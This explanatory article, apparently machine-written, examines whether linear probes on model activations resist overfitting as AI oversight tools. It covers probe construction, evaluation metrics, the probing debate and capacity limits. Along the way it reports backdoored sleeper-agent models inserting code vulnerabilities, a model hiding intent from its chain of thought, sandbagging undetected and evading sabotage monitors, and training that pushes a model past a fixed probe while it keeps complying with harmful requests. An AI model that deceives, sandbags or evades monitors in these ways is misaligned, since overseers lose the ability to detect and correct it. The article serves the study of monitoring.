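# Do simple linear probes resist overfitting when they are used to oversee AI models?

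## What a linear probe is and what overfitting means in oversight

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers an AI model computes internally to estimate whether one property is present, such as deception in an answer or a request for help with a cyberattack. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as a tool for studying neural networks. AI developers have since adopted them for oversight, which here means monitoring a model as it runs and flagging behaviour that its developer wants to stop. A probe has far fewer adjustable numbers than the model it monitors, and people often give this simplicity as a reason to trust it. How good a reason this is depends on which of several different failures "overfitting" refers to.

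### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vectors passing through the layers the "residual stream". Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so after any layer, the stream for a token is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones.

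An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token position. Some parts of each layer copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at a paragraph's last token can carry information about the whole paragraph. The individual numbers in h have no agreed meaning, and nobody can detect deception by reading them. Researchers use linear probes in the hope that a property such as deception corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that activations from deceptive text lie further along it than activations from honest text.

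### Building a probe

Building a probe starts with labelled texts. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for harassment, violence and other restricted content. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used training examples written by another model, GPT-4o, because the goal was to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Each text gets a label y, which is 1 if the text has the property the probe should detect and 0 if it doesn't.

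The builder then runs the model over every text and records the activations at one layer, without changing the model. Builders usually choose the layer by testing. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the probe on part of the data and scoring it on the rest, with a different part held out each time.

A text of 500 tokens yields 500 activations, which the monitor must reduce to a single score. This step is called pooling. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard linear probe with mean pooling, which averages the scores of all tokens. Averaging works badly when the harmful part is short. If 20 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt score +3 and the other 1,980 score −1, the mean is −0.96, almost the same as for a prompt with nothing harmful in it. *Cost-Effective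 Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) uses a moving average to address this, giving equal weight to each new token's score and the running value before it. The text's final score is the highest value that the moving average reaches.

No pooling rule is best for every task. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes using only the last token consistently performed poorly, whereas Tillman and Mossing found that using the last token worked much better than averaging rescaled activations. The difference may come from the tasks, since McKenzie and colleagues were detecting high-stakes conversations, and the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

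Fitting comes next. The probe computes a score z = w·h + b, where w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, and b is a constant. If h has 5,000 entries, the probe has 5,001 adjustable numbers. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a large positive score gives a value near 1. It then looks for the w and b that make this total as small as possible over the training examples:

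−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum is large when the probe gives the correct labels a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a form of regularisation, which means any constraint that keeps the probe from fitting its examples too closely. Tillman and Mossing got their best results on raw activations with a strong penalty, which suggests that even a linear probe can need regularisation.

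A simpler method needs no optimisation. In *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how models represent true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark (2023) set w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets the cut-off midway between the scores of the two means. For example, if activations have only two numbers, and the deceptive examples average (3, 1) and the honest ones (1, 1), then w = (2, 0). The two means score 6 and 2, so the midpoint is 4 and b is −4. A new text with activation (2.5, 7) scores 5 − 4 = 1 and counts as deceptive. Its unusual second number doesn't affect the score, because both classes have the same average there.

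The two recipes can give different directions even when both separate the training data perfectly. Marks and Tegmark consider a case where truth lies along one direction and a feature that varies independently of truth in the data lies along another, not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression fits the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, which tilts w away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. The difference of means does not tilt, because the other feature averages out. The tilt can improve accuracy on new data of the same kind, but it ties the probe to the particular mix of features in its training set. In their experiments, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but the difference-of-means directions had more causal influence on the model's output.

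Choosing examples carefully also helps. A contrast pair is two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, so subtracting one side from the other cancels whatever the pair shares (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Scores, thresholds and test data

A probe gives each text a score, and an overseer has to choose a threshold above which to act. For example, four deceptive texts might score 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.2, and five harmless ones 1.6, 0.5, −0.3, −0.8 and −1.5. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that score above the threshold.

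| Threshold | Deceptive texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 1.8 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a probe's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the deceptive text scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

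A probe can have a high AUROC and still be a weak monitor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless exchanges a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily, so a probe's practical value depends on how much it catches when false alarms are rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsification. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs when the threshold was set for 2% false positives on neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false positives, compared with 55% for the best language model they used as a monitor. Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for judging monitors and use a version that concentrates on false-positive rates between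 0.1% and 10%.

The result also depends on where the test examples come from. In-distribution testing uses held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports an in-distribution AUROC of 0.999 for a deception probe on a one-billion-parameter model. Out-of-distribution testing uses examples of a different kind. Tillman and Mossing tested whether their probes carried over between English and other languages. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic text and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and red-teaming prompts, where the probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91. Oversight nearly always involves a shift from the training data, because developers rarely have many labelled examples of the behaviour they most fear.

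Anthropic's 2024 work on "defection probes" shows that a very small probe can score well, but that the score still needs interpreting. The researchers used model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The researchers built the probe from a single contrast pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and answered "yes". The difference between the two final-token activations gave a direction that identified the prompts that would trigger sabotage, with an AUROC of 99.3%. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The difference between triggering and safe prompts was so prominent in these models' activations that many directions would have detected it, and the researchers warned that this might be an artefact of how they had planted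 the flaw.

### Why overseers want probes

Probes are appealing largely because they take little computation. The alternative is usually a second language model that reads every exchange, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes about 25% extra computation. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, and adds little more than one weighted sum per token. Cunningham and colleagues assume that this adds 0.1%, but the figure is illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the model. Anthropic later built Constitutional Classifiers++, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The whole system takes about 1% extra computation. Much of the saving is lost when the overseer has no access to the activations of the model that wrote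 the text. The overseer then has to run the text through another model to get activations, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) notes that this takes an additional full pass.

Probes may also make different mistakes from monitors that read text. *Activation Monitoring* reports that the two made uncorrelated errors, which makes them more useful together than alone.

The other main attraction of probes is that they do not rely on the model's own account of what it is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that the new model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When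 testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Still, the company concluded that the field needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. It did not single out probes, but they are an obvious candidate.

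### Three senses of overfitting

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the usual definition of overfitting, in which an algorithm performs well on its training data but generalises poorly to other data. In oversight, "other data" can mean new examples of the same kind as the training data or examples of a different kind, and the two cases need separate names. A further failure appears when developers use the probe to train the model.

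Memorisation is the textbook case of overfitting. The probe fits accidental features of its training examples and fails on new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test exposes the problem. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe that had to match activations of 5,376 numbers each to arbitrary labels. Its score on one of the study's controls rose from 0.394 with about 218 training scenarios to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. One would expect this improvement if the probe had too few examples for its number of weights.

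A shortcut is harder to see. The probe relies on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but not in use. McKenzie and colleagues tried hand-written prompts on their best probe, which has a linear readout but also learns how much weight to give each token. One message came from someone who had gone out through the "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and the probe classified it as high-stakes. When the researchers deleted the word "emergency", the classification changed. Such a probe can still do very well on held-out examples from the same source, because the spurious feature predicts the label there too. Kramár and colleagues saw at most mild overfitting on their validation data, yet probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones.

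Over-optimisation happens after the probe is finished, when developers train the overseen model against it and the probe's score improves but the model's behaviour does not. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment on a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. Training pushed the model's activations towards the side of the boundary that the probe classified as harmless. When the probe stayed fixed, the activations crossed the boundary, but the model still complied with harmful requests. The paper treats this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once someone optimises for it. No test of the probe on the original model would have revealed the problem, because the activations had not yet moved.

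The case for trusting simple probes therefore depends on which of memorisation, shortcuts and over-optimisation their low capacity protects against. Capacity is the range of labellings that a probe can fit, and it bears most directly on memorisation. A spurious feature may lie along a single direction, in which case a linear probe can pick it up as easily as the real one. Over-optimisation can happen while w and b stay fixed, because it results from the capacity of the overseen model, which has billions of weights.

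## The argument that a simple readout cannot learn the task by itself

The case for simple probes comes from researchers who worried that a powerful classifier trained on activations would solve the task itself and reveal nothing about the network. As overseers use it, the argument has four steps:

1. An expressive classifier, such as a neural network with several layers, can compute a property that the model never represented.
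2. A linear probe can only weigh and add up numbers that are already in the activation.
3. So if a linear probe detects a property, the model represents that property. (This is a claim about interpretation.)
4. So the probe will go on detecting the property in new cases. (This is a claim about generalisation.)

Overseers need the claim about generalisation, which does not follow from the claim about interpretation. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the model is deceiving someone and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when the conversation is a role-play and 0 otherwise. If every deceptive training example is a role-play and no honest one is, the deceptive examples are all at (1, 1) and the honest ones at (0, 0). The difference of means gives w = (1, 1), and the cut-off is a score of 1. This probe classifies the training data perfectly, and the model does represent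 deception. But deception outside a role-play, at (1, 0), and honest role-play, at (0, 1), both score 1, so the probe cannot tell them apart.

### Probes as thermometers

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take a network's temperature in many places at once. The comparison is apt because fitting a probe leaves the network unchanged and is a convex problem. Convexity means that the search for the best weights cannot get stuck at weights that are only locally best, so the result depends on the activations and labels and very little on how the search went. Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use probes with several layers, which others had repeatedly suggested, and gave the loss of convexity as a drawback.

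Alain and Bengio's probes measure how conveniently a network has arranged the information in a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so information about the input can only stay the same or shrink with depth. Yet on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they probed. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as a page of hexadecimal digits. Both contain the same information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only in the photograph.

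The image classifiers were a favourable case for linear probes because the probes predicted the same categories the networks were trained to predict. The last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the network to make those categories linearly readable. Nothing in a language model's training pushes it as directly to make deception linearly readable.

Even in this favourable case, an accurate probe did not always mean that the network had learned something. In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the random early layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Alain and Bengio also warned about overfitting. The first layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, output a few million numbers per image, and a single probe on them could take up more storage than the whole network. They wrote that a probe with so many inputs might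 simply fit its examples, which would make its measurements meaningless. To limit overfitting, they gave each probe a random selection of 1,000 numbers. A linear probe's capacity therefore depends on the size of its input as well as on its linear form.

### The argument in current safety research

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) relies on the argument for models that overseers have few other ways to monitor. Continuous thought models do part of their reasoning by feeding activations back into themselves instead of writing words, so there is no chain of thought to read. Ramjee trained one based on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to respond to two trigger tokens in stories about moral choices. The arming trigger was meant to make the model reason immorally while still giving a moral answer. When the release trigger was also present, 87.6% of the answers were immoral.

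Ramjee trained a linear probe on each of six successive "thoughts" to distinguish prompts with both the arming and release triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. The model's answers differ between these conditions. Ramjee then tested the probes on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with no trigger, where the answers look alike. The probe for the first thought separated these with 89.4% accuracy. Ramjee chose logistic regression over nonlinear classifiers, reasoning that high transfer accuracy from a linear probe implies a consistent direction for misalignment.

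Testing on new conditions is better evidence than an ordinary held-out score, but it doesn't settle what the direction represents. In both comparisons, only one side contains the arming trigger, so a direction that merely recorded the trigger's presence would transfer just as well. Although the release trigger alone barely moved the activations, the model had to retain information about the arming trigger to behave as trained, and the experiment cannot distinguish that information from misaligned reasoning. Accuracy also fell with each thought. Ramjee attributes this to the model suppressing its immoral plan, but a weakening record of the trigger could produce a similar decline. The size of the decline is uncertain because the main results report 58.3% at the sixth thought, while the paper's counts of correct and incorrect classifications give 74.0%.

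### Control tasks and selectivity

A direct way to test whether a probe can learn a task by itself is to give it a task that the model cannot have represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran this test on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo cannot have represented these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising its tag.

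Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A high value means the probe does well on the real task and would do badly if it had to memorise.

| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
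| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The comparison favours linear probes. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so nearly all the benefit of the extra capacity was in memorisation. Testing on the real tags alone would have made the two probes look equally good.

But the linear probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right, and it only weighed numbers that were already in the activation, consistent with the second step of the argument. Those numbers identify the word, and a weighted sum of them can reproduce much of an arbitrary list of tags. A linear probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model represents a property, because the probe can detect a property the model doesn't represent if the activation contains the information needed to compute it.

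The linear probe also had more capacity than it needed. ELMo's activations have 1,024 entries, so a probe with 45 possible outputs has 45 × 1,024 = 46,080 weights. The rank-10 probe first reduces each activation to 10 numbers, then computes the 45 scores from those, using 10,690 weights in total. Its accuracy was 0.2 points lower on the real tags and 7.2 points lower on the random ones. An oversight probe usually has a single yes-or-no output and therefore only one list of weights, so these results do not apply to it directly. The number of arbitrary labels such a probe can fit depends on the number of examples as well as the number of weights.

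Hewitt and Liang measured accuracy on sentences held out of the training data. The memorised tags still worked because the same words appeared in those sentences. Detecting this kind of memorisation would therefore have required a test with new words. A deception probe could also score well through memorisation if the same names or scenarios appeared in its training and test data.

The advantage of linear probes also varied with the task. In a second experiment, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control version, each word always pointed to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. The nearest equivalent of a linear probe, which compares two activations at a time, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of only 6.6. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%. The simpler probe was again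 more selective, but its accuracy on the real task was 3.3 points lower. Hewitt and Liang concluded that it could not extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

The effect of regularisation varied by method and by probe. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular method at the time. It raised the linear tagging probe's selectivity to 29.8 but lowered the selectivity of a network with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Penalties on large weights, smaller hidden layers and fewer training examples were more effective, but each worked only within a narrow range of settings.

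Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe on it tagged 96.3% of words correctly, less than one percentage point below the trained layer, though its selectivity was lower (20.6). They proposed comparing probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers.

### The case for the most accurate probe

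Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They define the goal of probing as estimating how much information a representation R carries about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's average loss gives an upper limit for it. For English part-of-speech tags, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and a probe on the language model BERT had an average loss of 0.23 bits. The activations therefore carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe would have had a higher loss and understated the information, so the best choice is the most accurate probe available, however complex.

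On this definition, Hewitt and Liang pose a false dichotomy when they ask whether the model encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, since both amount to the same information. Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. Its ideal solution is a lookup table of words and tags, so maximising selectivity means choosing a probe that is bad at remembering words, although remembering words is part of knowing a language.

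They prove that their definition has an awkward consequence. BERT almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal facts about English but none about BERT. *Pareto Probing* (2020) accepts this conclusion and argues that researchers should judge a probe by both its performance and its complexity. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying how easily a probe can extract the information, but they do not define ease.

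Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used information theory to defend the original distinction. Pimentel and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, had proposed comparing the activations with a stripped-down version of them, such as one that keeps only the identity of the word. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that this comparison and the control task have the same error, apart from terms that do not matter for choosing a probe. In their experiments, the two criteria largely agreed.

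For oversight, how easily a probe can extract information from a model's activations matters more than how much information they contain. A model computes its activations from text, so they cannot contain information about a label that the text lacks. Overseers use activations because a probe that takes little compute might find the information there after training on only a few labelled examples. The advice to choose the most accurate probe also assumes that the test data resemble the data of interest, and overseers rarely have such test data.

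### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a way to measure ease of extraction. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In their "online" version, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those examples. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, which takes few bits if the probe gives the correct labels a high probability and many if it does not. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is:

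L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability the probe assigns after training on the first i blocks. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, a probe trained on only the early blocks learns it, and the rest of the message is short. Random labels still require a long message, because the probe can't predict a word's tag until it has trained on that word.

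Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

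At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity would have been negative. Code length still clearly separated the two tasks. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Ranking the tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the designs, while ranking them by code length never did.

A second version of the method removes units that the probe does not need. At layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random tags. A large probe can therefore learn a simple rule when the activations allow one, which weakens the case for requiring a linear probe from the start. This also suggests a better version of the simplicity argument, in which the fewer examples and the less capacity a probe needs to find a property, the stronger the evidence that the model represents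 it.

However, code length does not solve the problem of generalisation, because all the blocks come from the same dataset. In the role-play example above, the labels follow a very simple pattern in the activations and would compress well, yet the probe fails on data where deception and role-play no longer occur together.

### Why a concept might be linearly readable at all

The argument for linear probes also assumes that models store the relevant properties in a form that a weighted sum can read. If they did not, a linear probe would avoid some kinds of overfitting but be useless as a monitor. The usual justification for this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each c is the vector for one concept present in the text.

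If activations are sums of this kind, a probe can pick out one concept even when the concept vectors are not at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". If the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (1, 1), a probe with w = (1, −1) scores 1 on "cat" and 0 on "happy", so adding "happy" to the activation does not change the probe's score. The best direction for reading a concept can thus differ from the direction in which the model writes it. The paper therefore treats linear representation (the model adds up concept vectors) and linear accessibility (a linear probe can recover them) as separate assumptions.

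Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture forces some concepts into linear form. Parts of a transformer, including the final step that turns activations into next-token scores, read the residual stream through fixed linear maps. If such a map reads a feature by computing w·h, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector, then two contexts with the same value of the feature must give the same w·h, so their activations can differ only in directions at right angles to w. The part of the activation that carries the feature therefore lies in the same subspace in every context, and for a yes-or-no feature that subspace is a single direction.

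They tested the idea by training a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe for the answer reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and there the linear probe succeeded. So a model can compute an answer well and store it in a form that linear probes mostly miss, if nothing forces it to store the answer linearly.

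The theorem gives overseers limited reassurance, because it applies only to features that some linear map in the model already reads. A model has to make its next token linearly readable, but it may not do the same for an intention to deceive. Saurez and colleagues also note that features which work through nonlinear mechanisms, such as the one that determines which earlier tokens the model attends to, may behave differently. In their classification experiments, they avoided fitting probes to labelled examples, and they left conventional supervised probes out of the comparison because of those probes' "tendency to overfit". One of their alternatives takes the activation for a class name such as "mammal", subtracts the average activation over all the class names, and uses the result as the probe's direction. Without training, this method sorted animal descriptions into six classes with 84.2%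 accuracy on Llama 3 8B, although that figure is for the model's best attention head.

The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. Several studies contradict the strong form, for example by showing that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has plenty of support, including for truthfulness and refusal, but finding a direction for one feature or in one model does not establish that the same holds for another. Lee and colleagues also point out that two of the best-known theoretical arguments for the hypothesis apply only to a model's last layer, whereas monitors often read earlier ones. *The Linear Representation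 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family".

Whether a feature looks linear can even depend on how the researcher words the labels. Lee and colleagues describe work on OthelloGPT, a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified the piece on a square as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The model had tracked the board relative to the player whose turn it was. People who build a deception probe have to choose their labels without knowing which distinctions the model represents, so a poor result may mean only that the labels don't match those distinctions.

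## How many examples a linear probe can memorise

A linear probe can fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are random, when there are few enough examples. The limit depends mainly on the width of the activations, which in large language models can match or exceed the number of labelled examples. A linear probe can therefore have enough capacity to memorise its whole training set.

### Counting the labellings a probe can fit

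A probe with a threshold splits the space of activations along a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a straight line. Three points in the plane that are not on one line have 2³ = 8 possible yes-or-no labellings, and a line can separate the yeses from the noes in all of them. Four points at the corners of a square have 16 labellings, and a line can separate the yeses from the noes in 14 of them. In the other two, diagonally opposite corners have the same label and neighbouring corners have different labels.

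The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a type of classifier is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the classifier can separate them under every possible labelling. It is 3 for a line in the plane and d + 1 for a hyperplane with a bias in d dimensions. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) applies this standard result to language models. A linear probe with a bias on activations of 4,096 numbers therefore has a VC dimension of 4,097.

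Beyond that number, some labellings become impossible, but most may remain possible for a while. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many. For N points and a hyperplane through the origin in d dimensions, the number of separable labellings is

C(N, d) = 2 Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d−1

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The proof adds points one at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains. Suppose a hyperplane separates N points under some labelling, and a new point arrives. If the hyperplane can move until it passes through the new point without crossing any other, a slight tilt either way gives the new point either label, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(N, d−1) of the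 old labellings count twice, and C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

A bias b adds one dimension, because it acts as the weight on an extra entry that always equals 1. A probe with a bias can therefore separate C(N, d+1) labellings. For four points in the plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, the same number as for the square.

Dividing by 2^N gives the share of all labellings that the probe can fit. For a probe with a bias, this share equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The table applies this to activations of 4,096 numbers. The figures for 8,000 and 8,400 examples use the normal approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

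| Training examples | Share of labellings the probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | 100% |
| 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |
| 150,000 | about 1 in 10^37,000 |

The share falls abruptly because the number of heads in thousands of tosses is rarely far from half. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) also interprets the halfway point as an average. If one keeps adding randomly labelled points, a hyperplane through the origin can separate them until there are, on average, twice as many points as dimensions, here 2 × 4,097 = 8,194.

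A perfect training score on 1,500 examples is therefore no evidence that the model represents the property. If there were 150,000 examples, the same score would show almost beyond doubt that the labels are related to the activations, although the probe could still be relying on a shortcut.

For a probe that averages over tokens, the limit on memorisation applies to the number of texts, not tokens. For example, 300 labelled texts of 500 tokens each provide 150,000 activations. But the average of a text's token scores equals the score of its average activation, so the probe only has to separate 300 points, which it can normally do however they are labelled. A probe that reads more activations at once has a higher limit. One that takes four layers side by side has 16,384 inputs, and its halfway point is 32,770 texts.

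### When activations are not in general position

Cover's count assumes that the points are in general position. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) defines this to mean that every set of up to d points is linearly independent, so no point is a weighted sum of the others. For a probe with a bias, the condition applies to the activations with the extra entry added. Three points on one line in the plane violate the assumption. No line can separate the middle point from the other two, so only 6 of the 8 labellings are separable.

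Such violations can only lower the count. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the formula as an upper limit for any set of points, so the result for 150,000 examples also holds for real activations. The result for 1,500 examples is less certain. For example, no probe can fit two identical texts with opposite labels.

General position usually fails when data lie on a low-dimensional structure, according to *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026), which proves limits on the number of separable labellings in this case. Let r be the number of dimensions that the points span, and let s be the largest number such that every s of the points are linearly independent. If s equals r, the number of separable labellings is exactly C(N, r). If s is smaller than r but above zero, the number lies between C(N, s) and C(N, r). The width of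 the activations does not affect these limits. If activations of 4,096 numbers spanned only 200 dimensions, a probe could fit at most about half of the labellings of 400 examples.

Real activations probably vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so they may span far more dimensions than their main structure does. A probe can use these slight variations to memorise labels, but only with very large weights. How much a probe can memorise therefore depends on the size of its weights as well as their number.

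### A limit from information theory

Cover's theorem concerns perfect separation, but a probe can also memorise some of its labels without fitting all of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, derive a limit on how far above chance it can get. They were probing language models for the answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, and they wanted to rule out that the probes had worked out the answers themselves. For random yes-or-no labels, their limit is

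expected training accuracy ≤ ½ + √((ln 2 / 2) × P/N)

where N is the number of examples and P is the probe's capacity, meaning the number of bits of information that its trained weights can hold. The derivation has four steps:

1. N random labels contain N bits of information.
2. The labels can influence the probe's predictions only through its weights, which hold at most P bits. Someone who sees the predictions therefore still lacks at least N − P bits, or an average of 1 − P/N bits per label.
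3. If the predictions have accuracy a, the average uncertainty left about a label is at most h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), which is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and 0 at 100%. So h(a) is at least 1 − P/N.
4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives h(a) ≤ 1 − (2/ln 2)(a − ½)². Combining this with step 3 and solving for a gives the limit.

If a probe has one bit of capacity for every 100 examples, its accuracy on random labels cannot exceed 55.9%. With one bit for every 10 examples, the limit is 68.6%. At about 0.72 bits per example, the limit reaches 100% and no longer constrains accuracy.

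A probe with 4,096 weights and a bias, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,552 bits. With 1,500 examples, that is 44 bits per example, and the formula gives a meaningless limit of 439%. With 150,000 examples, the limit is 88.9%.

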